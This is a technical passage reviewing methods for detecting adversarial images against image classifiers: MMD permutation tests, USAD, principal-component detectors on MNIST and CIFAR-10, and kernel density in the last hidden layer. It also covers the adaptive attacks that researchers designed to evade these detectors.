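Two finite sets will differ a little by chance even if they come from the same distribution, and a permutation test measures how much. The defender pools the two sets, then repeatedly shuffles the pool, splits it into two new sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. If both sets came from one distribution, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so its MMD should not be unusually large. The p-value is the share of all splits, including the original, whose MMD is at least as large as the original's. A defender who flags the batch whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of natural batches.

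Suppose four natural images have average brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four incoming images have 5, 6, 7 and 8. The test compares them by brightness alone, with $\sigma = 1$. The similarity is 0.61 for images one unit apart, 0.14 for two units and 0.01 for three. The average over pairs is 0.35 within each set and 0.057 between the sets, so the estimate of MMD² is $0.35 + 0.35 - 2 \times 0.057 \approx 0.59$. There are 70 ways to split eight images into two sets of four. Only the original split and the same split with the sets swapped reach 0.59, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the defender flags the batch. With three images in each set there are only 20 splits, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however strange the batch was.

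Larger sets have too many splits to list, so the defender samples them at random. Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 resamplings per test.

### Fifty images are usually enough

Grosse and colleagues ran each test 200 times on fresh random samples and counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if all 200 runs flagged it. The test accepted natural batches about 95% of the time, as expected. On MNIST, the test needed 50 digits for the fast gradient sign method, 100 for the saliency-map attack, and only 10 for an attack on a linear support vector machine. On the DREBIN apps and a set of medical measurements from blood serum, 50 or fewer adversarial inputs were enough for every attack tested.

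The exception was an attack on a decision tree trained on MNIST, which the test could not confidently detect even with 500 digits. This attack changes about one pixel per digit. In sets of 1,000, the altered digits were as close to the training digits as untouched test digits were, with an MMD of 0.100 compared with 0.105.

The same measurements included some ordinary image operations. Subsampling the digits gave the largest MMD in the experiment, 2.159, while no attack gave more than 0.603. Mirroring them gave 0.306, more than the saliency-map attack (0.14) and the weaker of two fast-gradient attacks (0.281). So a large MMD is a sign that something has changed, but the cause may be harmless. MMD and energy distance can also disagree. The subsampled digits had an energy distance of 102.7, lower than the 130.9 for untouched digits.

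Grosse and colleagues tried to reduce the batch size by comparing images only within one class. In one version of the test, this cut the number of images needed to detect digits altered by the saliency-map attack from 100 to 50. Their text and table are inconsistent about whether it is better to group images by original label or by the label the classifier assigned. This matters for a defence because the defender knows only the assigned label.

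### Does a wrong label imply a different distribution?

These experiments followed from Grosse and colleagues' argument that adversarial images must be distributed differently from training images, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. The same reasoning applies to natural images that the classifier mislabels. A network with 99.2% accuracy mislabels about 80 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. If those 80 had the same distribution as digits in general, the network would label nearly all of them correctly, so their distribution must be different, even though all 80 are natural digits from the test set. The two distributions are almost as different as distributions can be. Let $M$ be the set of images that the network mislabels. A mislabelled digit is in $M$ with probability 1 and a random digit with probability 0.008, and the difference of 0.992 is close to the maximum of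 1.

The argument therefore shows that adversarial images have a different distribution, but not that any of them is improbable as a natural image. The only difference it establishes is that they are concentrated where the classifier makes mistakes, as the attacker intended, and detecting this may require knowing the true labels.

The argument Grosse and colleagues gave also does not fully support the test. They wrote that adversarial images are consistent with the true distribution of their class, since an adversarial 7 is still a 7, but differ from the classifier's learned approximation of that distribution. The test, however, compares adversarial images with training images, which are samples from the true distribution. Images can differ from the classifier's approximation without differing from those samples.

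The test is consistent, meaning it detects any fixed difference once the samples are large enough. But no single batch size works for every difference, so consistency is little help against an attacker. An attacker who knows the defender tests 50 images at a time can look for adversarial images that take 5,000 to detect. Grosse and colleagues claimed that small batches are enough only for existing attacks.

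### A stronger attack and three repairs

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with images from their own attack, made without trying to evade the test. After confirming that the test accepted natural images, they found that it also accepted 100 adversarial MNIST digits and, on CIFAR-10, a batch of 10,000 adversarial images, one for every image in the test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

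The small size of the perturbation largely explains the CIFAR-10 result. With colour values between 0 and 1, two random CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart in L2 distance, while the attack moved each image by an average of 0.169. If the perturbation points in a direction unrelated to the difference between two images, it changes their squared distance by less than one part in 10,000, so the value of a kernel that depends only on pixel distance barely changes.

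Carlini and Wagner's written description of the permutation test has the rejection rule backwards, but this probably doesn't explain why the test failed. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, stated the rule correctly, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and also found that the Gaussian-kernel test failed. They attributed the failure to three omissions in the earlier work and proposed a fix for each.

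The first was the choice of kernel. Gao and colleagues added a comparison of the classifier's internal activations, taken from its second-to-last layer:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y) + \epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the activations, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and $\epsilon_0$ is a number between 0 and 1. Keeping $q$ and $\epsilon_0$ preserves the guarantee that the MMD is zero only for identical distributions. Comparing activations makes sense because an attack that barely alters the pixels must still alter the activations enough to change the label.

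The second omission was tuning the kernel's bandwidth, which can make the test miss a difference if chosen badly. Gao and colleagues set aside 500 reference images and 500 suspect images to choose the kernel's parameters, maximising the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation. They then ran the test on the remaining images. The kernel therefore adapts to whatever attack is present, but the defender has to collect many suspect images first.

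The third was dependence between images. A permutation test assumes the images are independent draws. If an attacker makes four adversarial versions of each photograph, a batch of 500 contains only 125 different photographs, and chance differences between sets will be larger than the test estimates by shuffling. Gao and colleagues replaced shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights correlated from one image to the next. This brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

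However, the excess false alarms they showed came from comparing adversarial images with other adversarial images. A defender's false alarms come from batches of natural images, so the correction matters mainly if natural inputs depend on one another, as successive video frames do.

With all three repairs, the test detected each of the six attacks more often than the other tests in the comparison. But the attacks could make large changes, with limits ranging from 6 to 20 brightness levels per colour value. Even the smallest limit permits an L2 distance of 1.3, nearly eight times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. The results show that the Gaussian kernel was a poor choice, but not whether a better test would have caught the much smaller perturbations of 2017.

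Gao and colleagues also attacked their own test. They attacked a version with fixed kernel parameters, arguing that an attacker cannot target the tuned kernel because the defender tunes it only after the batch arrives. Images optimised only to lower the test's criterion fooled the classifier 89% of the time, while images optimised to also raise the classifier's loss fooled it only 61% of the time. The test still detected both kinds. Oddly, adding a term for fooling the classifier made the attack worse at fooling it, which suggests that the optimisation was not working well. An attacker could also simulate the tuning step and optimise against the result, but Gao and colleagues did not try this.

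### Scores from diffusion models

Another approach uses the MMD to compare scores estimated by a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to generate images from noise by removing the noise in small steps, and in the process it learns to estimate the score. The score is the gradient of the log probability density, which points in the direction that makes an image more probable fastest. In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the score at a single image contains too little information for reliable detection, so they used the expected score over multiple perturbations of the image.

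Zhang and colleagues then computed an MMD between the resulting statistic for one test image and the same statistic for a set of natural images, so their detector can classify images one at a time. They proved that this MMD is larger between natural and adversarial images than among natural images, and reported better detection than earlier methods. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) nevertheless regard the method as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

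### Comparing spread as well as averages

Zhou and colleagues returned to batches in June 2026, with the aim of making them smaller. They argued that the MMD mostly registers shifts in the average position of a set of images, whereas attacks often change how widely the classifier's activations are spread. Their first statistic, the variance discrepancy, measures the spread of each set as

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')],$$

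computed on the activations, and squares the difference between the two spreads. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)=1$, so $V$ is one minus the average similarity within the set.

In the brightness example above, both sets have a spread of $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, so the variance discrepancy is zero even though the sets don't overlap. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their test is not designed to detect pure shifts like this one.

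The second statistic measures how unstable the activations are. It adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the activations vary together, and uses an MMD to compare these patterns between the two sets. The complete test, USAD, combines both statistics and gives less weight to the information they share.

USAD flagged every batch of 10 adversarial CIFAR-10 images when each colour value changed by up to 4/255 and the false alarm rate was 5%. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29% of such batches. Changes of only 1/255 were harder to detect, and USAD flagged about 80% of batches of 50.

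Zhou and colleagues then tried attacks that raise the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic in use. The table gives the share of adversarial batches that each statistic flagged, again with changes of up to 4/255.

| Statistic | Ordinary attack, batch of 10 | Adaptive attack, batch of 10 | Adaptive attack, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Noise instability | 49% | 39% | 91% |
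| USAD (both) | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The variance discrepancy worked better against an ordinary attack but was much easier to evade. USAD held up well, and Zhou and colleagues described it as robust to a well-designed adaptive attack.

A second adaptive attack in the same paper did much better, and USAD flagged only 45% of batches of 50. The attack followed Carlini and Wagner's method, which keeps the distortion small, and added a term for evading the detector. Its average L2 distortion was 0.072, whereas a limit of 4/255 per colour value permits up to 0.87. The high detection rates in the table are therefore probably partly due to an attack that changed the images more than necessary.

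Even 45% may be too favourable to the defender. This attack took 200 gradient steps per image with one fixed trade-off constant, while Carlini and Wagner's original attack searches for the best constant and takes up to 200,000 steps. Still, USAD did better than a recent single-image detector, which caught none of the images from the same kind of attack.

### Hiding among natural inputs

The batches so far contained only adversarial images, but an attacker can mix a few adversarial images with many natural ones. Grosse and colleagues found that their test became less reliable as the share of natural images in the batch rose, and gave this as their main reason for adding the outlier class.

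USAD tolerates a higher share of clean images in a batch than earlier tests, but it still misses most batches in which very few images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues tested it with changes of up to 8/255 and 100 reference images. When one image in ten was adversarial, it flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When one in twenty was adversarial, it flagged only 40% of batches of 1,000, and at one in a hundred it flagged 7%, barely more than the false alarm rate.

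Zhou and colleagues also worked out why dilution is so effective. If a fraction $\eta$ of the batch is adversarial, the difference between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to $\eta$, and the amount of data needed to detect it grows as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the adversarial share quadruples the data needed. For $n$ reference images and $m$ incoming ones, the relevant amount of data is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m},$$

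which can never exceed $n$. With 100 reference images, going from 50 incoming images to 1,000 raises it only from 33 to 91.

By the same rule, if one input in 10,000 were adversarial, the defender would need an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of about 33 million to match the 65% detection rate that USAD achieved when one input in ten was adversarial. Both sets would have to contain tens of millions of images. The test is much better suited to detecting an attacker who sends many adversarial images in a short time.

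Very large batches would also make false alarms from harmless changes more common, since a consistent test detects any difference once the batch is large enough. Zhou and colleagues measured such false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, a set of ordinary photographs that serves as a new test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 50 images per batch, the variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of batches and the noise statistic 7.8%, instead of the nominal 5%. Raising the thresholds lowered both rates to 1%, and each statistic still caught more than 99% of fully adversarial batches with changes of up to 4/255. But higher thresholds also make diluted attacks easier to miss, because a batch with a few adversarial images can differ from the reference set no more than a batch of new, harmless photographs does.

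## Principal components and the blank borders of MNIST digits

Tests based on the pixel distance between whole images can miss small perturbations. An alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by its position along a fixed set of directions. Natural images vary a lot along some of these directions and hardly at all along others. If Tanay and Griffin are right about tilted boundaries, adversarial perturbations should show up along the directions in which natural images hardly vary.

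### Directions of high and low variance

PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on until there are as many directions as pixels. These directions are the principal components. An image's coefficient on a component is its distance from the average image along that direction.

In images of only two neighbouring pixels, the pixels usually have similar brightness, so plotting one value against the other gives a narrow diagonal cloud. The leading principal component runs along the cloud and measures overall brightness, and the other runs across it and measures the difference between the pixels. If the standard deviation is 0.3 along the cloud and 0.02 across it, brightening both pixels by 0.1 moves the image 0.14 along the cloud, or about half a standard deviation. Brightening one pixel and darkening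 the other by 0.1 moves the image the same distance across the cloud, which is about seven standard deviations.

Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation is called whitening. With $\mu$ for the average image, $u_j$ for component $j$ and $\lambda_j$ for the variance along it, the whitened coefficient is

$$z_j = \frac{u_j^\top (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}.$$

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 86 of MNIST's 784 principal components account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 98 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

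### Unusual weight on the last components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector from the lowest-variance principal components. They whitened each image, took its coefficients on those components, and used the variance of the coefficients as the score. They started at the 700th component on MNIST and the 2,500th on CIFAR-10.

The score perfectly separated natural images from fast-gradient images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against an iterative attack with smaller steps, the AUC was 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two datasets. On MNIST, every fast-gradient image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for natural images.

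This looked like direct evidence that adversarial images are improbable. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the components from natural images alone, so the score could not have learned the texture of one attack, as a detector network can during training. The score also amounts to a crude density estimate. If natural images followed a Gaussian distribution, an image's log density would be a constant minus half the sum of its squared whitened coefficients, so large values on the last components would mean low density.

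Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added penalties to the iterative attack to keep the score within one standard deviation of the average for natural images, and the attack then failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. This condition was stricter than evasion requires, since many natural images would also fail it (about a third, if the scores followed a bell curve). They warned that later attacks might bypass the detector completely.

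### What the last components of MNIST contain

Carlini and Wagner first reproduced the MNIST result with their own attack. For each component they computed the average absolute coefficient over a set of $N$ images,

$$S(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\text{PCA}(X_i)_j\right|,$$

once for natural images and once for adversarial ones. The two sets matched on the leading components and differed substantially on the last ones. Against an attacker unaware of it, the detector worked.

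They then looked at which pixels the last components represent and found that these components are concentrated on the border of the image. This is because of how the dataset was made. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, quote the original procedure, which shrinks each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and places it in a 28-by-28 image with its centre of gravity in the middle. If every box were exactly centred, 384 of the 784 pixels would always be blank. Lopsided digits extend into this border, but the outermost pixels are still zero in almost every image.

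As a result, the last 74 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set, which is probably only rounding error. Whitening divides each component by the square root of its variance. Even if every pixel varied as much as its range allows, moving an image by one brightness level (1/255) along one of these components would change it by more than 200 billion standard deviations. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST score used about 85 components, and 74 of them were of this kind by Carlini and Wagner's count.

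Ordinary attacks disturb the border because their objective doesn't penalize changes there. Training may also leave the network sensitive to those changes. In a fully connected network, each training step changes a pixel's weights in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weights of a pixel that is always zero stay at their random starting values. Melamed and colleagues proved that when a two-layer network is trained on data with such empty directions, its output still has a slope along them. For 74 empty directions out of 784, with half the hidden units active, their formula gives a slope of at least 0.15 with 99% probability. But at that slope the attacker would have to move the image by more than 6 to change the network's output by 1, so the border may not be much use to an attacker. The proof doesn't cover convolutional networks, which apply the same weights all over the image.

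The gap between clean and adversarial MNIST images was real, but it arose because the digits have blank borders and the attacks were not constrained to keep them blank. An image with one faint grey pixel in the corner would also be flagged, whether or not it fooled the classifier.

### Does the gap vanish on CIFAR-10?

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on them, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images and concluded that the detector is specific to MNIST.

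Hendrycks and Gimpel tested much larger attacks, which may be why their AUC of over 92% on CIFAR-10 seems to contradict that result. A fast-gradient step of 10/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.2 in L2 distance, 13 times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack moved images by an average of 0.43 in a companion experiment with similar settings.

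Later work also found signs of attacks in the principal components of CIFAR-10 images. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) examined attacks that change each colour value by at most a fixed amount, set between 1/255 and 8/255. Natural and adversarial images were indistinguishable on the major components but clearly distinguishable on the least significant ones, where even a small perturbation is large compared with the natural variance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that adversarial perturbations lie mostly along the middle and lowest components, with very little along the top ones. If the top components approximate the data manifold, this supports the idea that attacks move images off it.

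Unconstrained attacks on photographs do seem to change the low-variance components disproportionately, but a detector can rely on this only if an attacker has to change those components.

### Classifying from the leading components

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) proposed a related defence that relabels images instead of flagging them. The defence discards the low-variance components and trains the classifier on the rest, so an attacker would have only the leading components to manipulate.

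Removing low-variance components can make a linear classifier harder to attack. A component with a hundredth of another's variance needs ten times the weight to have the same influence on the score. The shortest path to the decision boundary runs along the weight vector, so the attacker moves mostly along heavily weighted, low-variance components. Removing them discards a little information the classifier could use, but it also stops the attacker from using them to cross the boundary with a small change to the input.

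The defence worked well for linear support vector machines on MNIST, even against an attacker who knew about it. Keeping 80 components raised the distance needed to fool the classifier on half the test digits from 0.16 to 0.95, and lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6%. The gain was smaller for a fully connected neural network, where keeping 40 components raised the distance Carlini and Wagner's attack needed for a 90% success rate from 1.5 to 2.16.

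Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the neural-network version with 26 different numbers of components, from 9 to 784. The most robust network used 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that kept all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, and less accurate.

Part of the problem is that PCA coefficients have no spatial arrangement, so a convolutional network can't use them. To separate the effect of PCA from that of the architecture, Carlini and Wagner tested a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. It reduces each image to its leading components, converts the result back into an image and passes that to a convolutional network. With at least 25 components, this network was 99% accurate but no harder to fool than a convolutional network without the reduction. Bhagoji and colleagues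 had also found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network.

This result also makes it possible to evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. An attacker can search for adversarial images that differ from the original only in the first $K$ components. The later coefficients don't change, so a score computed from them is the same as for the original. Carlini and Wagner generated such images and confirmed that the detector missed them.

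Hendrycks and Gimpel's own attempt probably failed because they let the attack change every pixel while penalising abnormal scores. On MNIST, the slightest change to a border pixel would have pushed the score far out of range. Confining the search to the leading principal components avoids this problem.

### Components of the hidden layers

PCA can also be applied inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) used 50,000 images to compute the principal components of activations in the first fully connected layer of a large ImageNet classifier. They then compared these images with 4,000 adversarial images made by Szegedy and colleagues' method. The adversarial images looked ordinary on the two leading components, but some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average on the last components.

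A classifier built on these last components separated the two sets with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li did not adopt it. They reasoned that these components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew of the defence could remove the trace without weakening the attack. Carlini and Wagner exploited the same weakness in the pixel-based detector the following year.

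Li and Li instead took statistics from each convolutional layer, including PCA coefficients, extreme values and quartiles, and trained a linear classifier at every layer. They arranged the classifiers in a cascade, where each stage accepts images that look natural and passes suspicious ones to the next. On ImageNet, the cascade was 83% accurate for one network and 91% for a deeper one.

The cascade did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though they trained it on images from that attack and did not try to evade it. Its first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST digits and wrongly flagged 37% of natural ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%. The full cascade wrongly flagged 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

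The figures for the full cascade need some caution because Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it as adversarial, whereas Li and Li's rejects it only if every stage does. If the experiment followed their description, false alarms would have accumulated across stages, which the original design avoids. The first-stage figures don't depend on this rule and are poor enough to show that the detector fails on these two datasets. Carlini and Wagner did not test it on ImageNet, where Li and Li had reported their results, but argued that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

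### MNIST and CIFAR-10 as test beds

The blank border is one of several unusual features of MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that most defences that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10, and that the kernel density detector, the most effective of the ten on MNIST, failed completely on CIFAR-10. They recommended against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone.

MNIST pixels are also nearly all black or white, while CIFAR-10 colour values spread over the whole range. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. When they pushed CIFAR-10's colour values towards 0 and 1, leaving the objects recognisable, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images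 fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits made robustness harder to achieve. A defence can therefore look strong on MNIST partly because of how the pixels are distributed, though Ding and colleagues could not fully explain this effect.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that adversarial perturbations for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are high-frequency noise, meaning fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. For ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, it found that the perturbations that matter most have low to middle frequencies. Many researchers had believed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, and some built defences that blur it away. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that attacks also shift towards low frequencies when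 the model is more robust. A detector that looks for fine-grained noise might therefore do well on CIFAR-10 but miss attacks on larger photographs, or on a more robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

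## Kernel density in the last hidden layer

A kernel density estimate gives an image a high score if many training images lie close to it. In the 2017 paper where they argued that adversarial images leave the data manifold, Feinman and colleagues measured closeness by the distance between activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. Distances between pixels work poorly for this score, because a small perturbation barely changes them.

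### Near or far from the assigned class

The detector starts from the label the classifier assigned. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a truck as a ship. Natural pictures of ships occupy their own part of the data manifold, and Feinman and colleagues assumed that the altered picture does not lie on that part. They distinguished three places where the picture could be.

The altered truck may be far from the ships if the attack crossed the decision boundary in a region with no natural images. A density estimate for ships can detect it there. The truck may instead lie in a pocket close to the ships but far from the decision boundary, where Feinman and colleagues expected it to be very hard to detect. Or it may be close to both the ships and the boundary. Density helps little in that case, but the classifier's output should be uncertain, so they added a second score that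 measures how much the output varies when dropout switches off random units.

### The density score

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $t$ the label that the classifier assigned to $x$, and $X_t$ the set of training images with label $t$. The score is

$$\hat{K}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the detector flags $x$ if the score is below a threshold. The exponential is a Gaussian kernel, as in the two-sample tests, so each training image contributes between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the most distant images, but their attack and results make sense only with it.

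Feinman and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because earlier work suggested that deep layers flatten the curved manifold of images, which makes distances more meaningful.

Suppose the layer has a single unit. Three training ships have activations 1, 2 and 3, three training trucks have 7, 8 and 9, and the classifier's boundary is at 5. With $\sigma = 1$, a slightly unusual truck with activation 6 has a density of 0.13 among the trucks. If an attack moves it just past the boundary, to 4.9, its density among the ships is 0.009, so a threshold of 0.05 would catch it. If the attack continues to 3.5, the density rises to 0.30, more than twice that of the original picture.

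The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. At $\sigma = 0.3$, a ship at 2.5, halfway between two training ships, scores an eighth as much as one at 2, so the detector would flag ordinary images in the gaps between training images. At $\sigma = 10$, the altered truck at 4.9 scores 0.91 and a ship at 2 scores 0.99, so the estimate hardly separates them. Feinman and colleagues recommended choosing the value that makes the training data most likely. Their released code, *detecting adversarial samples*, uses 1.20 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for SVHN's house numbers, and includes a warning that a different network needs a new value.

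### How often the density fell

Feinman and colleagues first followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of the basic iterative method. The density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong class, and the two densities usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed.

They then attacked test images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and compared the density of each adversarial image with that of its original. The table gives the share of images whose density fell, and the AUC of a detector that combines density with dropout uncertainty.

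| Attack | MNIST, density fell | MNIST, combined AUC | CIFAR-10, density fell | CIFAR-10, combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the first wrong label | 98.0% | 97.2% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Basic iterative, run well past the boundary | 90.5% | 82.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Saliency map | 98.5% | 98.1% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.4% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

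Over all attacks together, the combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. It did better than either score alone.

Feinman and colleagues described the method as independent of the attack algorithm. The density and uncertainty scores are, but they trained the logistic regression that combines the scores on images from the same attacks they tested. With only two inputs, the regression could not learn an attack's texture as a detector network can, but it could still weight density and uncertainty to suit those attacks.

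The detector was supposed to accept noisy copies of natural images as well as the natural images themselves. For the fast-gradient and iterative attacks, Feinman and colleagues made the copies by adding Gaussian noise with the same average L2 size as the adversarial perturbation. For the other two attacks, which push a few pixels to their minimum or maximum, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. Without these copies, a detector that reacted to any disturbance would have scored well. It would also have rejected many harmless inputs, since the noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 98.7% to 97.2% on MNIST and from 82.6% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10.

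The noisy copies also show that the size of the change does not explain the fall in density. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack had a lower density than their own noisy copies.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner found that density detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they compared the density of the original with that of the closest adversarial image they could find. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had the higher density.

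This rules out any useful threshold in their setting. If the detector flags an adversarial image, either the original's density was also below the threshold, making it a false positive, or the attack lowered the density, which happened in at most 20% of cases. The true positive rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch at most 21% of attacks, and its AUC could not exceed 68%.

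Yet Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92% of CIFAR-10 images under an attack by the same authors. The two experiments differed in several ways.

Carlini and Wagner used the version of the attack that minimises the L2 distance, while Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible but may change each one a lot. The L0 perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 that the L2 version needed. Such a large change could easily move the activations into an unusual region. But size is probably not the whole explanation, because density also fell for 76% of images under the iterative attack that stopped at the first wrong label, whose perturbations averaged only 0.48.

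Targeting probably matters less, because Carlini and Wagner always aimed at a chosen wrong label, and the loss function that Feinman and colleagues give for the L0 attack also contains a target. But neither group explains how it picked its targets, and a distant target could leave the activations in a different place from a nearby one.

The networks also differed. Feinman and colleagues' 12-layer convolutional network had 82.6% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner's residual network, which had shortcut connections between layers, had 91.5%.

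A later experiment suggests that neither the network type nor the L2 attack is enough to produce the reversal. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, with 92.9% accuracy, and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Density alone separated natural from adversarial images with an AUC of 95.3%, which would be impossible if 80% of the adversarial images had gained density. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, possibly the bandwidth, which Carlini and Wagner do not report.

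When Pang and colleagues pushed the images further into the wrong class, with a confidence setting of $\kappa = 10$, the AUC fell to 75.4%. This drop is consistent with the example above, although the AUC is still better than the 68% limit. So neither the 80% figure nor the 92% figure holds for CIFAR-10 in general. Whether an attack lowers the density depends on the network, the detector's settings and where the attacker chooses to stop.

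### An attack with a density penalty

On MNIST, where density did detect the ordinary attack, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss term to evade it:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \hat{K}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

They set $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log \hat{K}$ on the training images. The penalty is therefore zero when the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images, and grows as the density falls below that level.

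Taking the logarithm, like using logits instead of probabilities, keeps the gradient from vanishing. At a distance of $5\sigma$ from a single training image, the density is only $e^{-25}$ and almost flat, but its negative logarithm is the squared distance divided by $\sigma^2$, which still has a steep slope.

The attack has two stages. The first ignores the detector and finds an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually flags. The second starts from that image and minimises

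$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss for reaching the target label. Splitting the search allows a different constant $c$ for each stage, so the attacker doesn't need to find one value that suits both changing the label and raising the density.

This produced MNIST digits that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. The average distortion rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, and Carlini and Wagner judged that people could begin to notice the changes. A smaller increase may be enough, though. A defender who wants few false alarms has to accept natural images with a density well below the median, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the median.

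Carlini and Wagner suggested that density works better on MNIST because the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on hidden-layer features. Earlier work had found that support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which are very similar, resist attacks on MNIST fairly well.

To save computation, the attack estimated the density from only 100 random training images. A sample of this size is usually enough because the density is an average over the training images of a class. If the standard deviation of the kernel values is about equal to their mean, the sample average will typically be within 10% of the full average. A 10% error shifts the log density by about 0.1, whereas the log density of the altered truck in the example had to rise by 2.7 to match that of the original.

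The attacker doesn't need the defender's images either. Carlini and Wagner built the defender's density estimate from the first 95% of the training data and the attacker's from the remaining 5%. The attack still succeeded with the same distortion, though the attacker did have the classifier and therefore its hidden layer.

### Why the classifier's own features are a weak witness

The classifier computes its label from the last hidden layer alone, so any attack that changes the label has to move that layer's activations across the decision boundary to the wrong class's side. This generally raises their density under the wrong class, but the detector flags an input only if that density is low.

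*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured this movement in the last convolutional layer. The features of many adversarial images were far from those of real images of their original class, and the great majority were close to those of the target class.

Density can work against an attacker unaware of the detector because an adversarial image can move towards a class without landing in a dense part of it. An attack that only has to change the label can stop before it reaches the natural images, or go past them. Going too far is a likely reason why density fell for almost every CIFAR-10 image when Feinman and colleagues ran the iterative method well past the decision boundary. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the classifier was more confident about images from this attack than about natural images, but density still detected them with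 an AUC of 100%.

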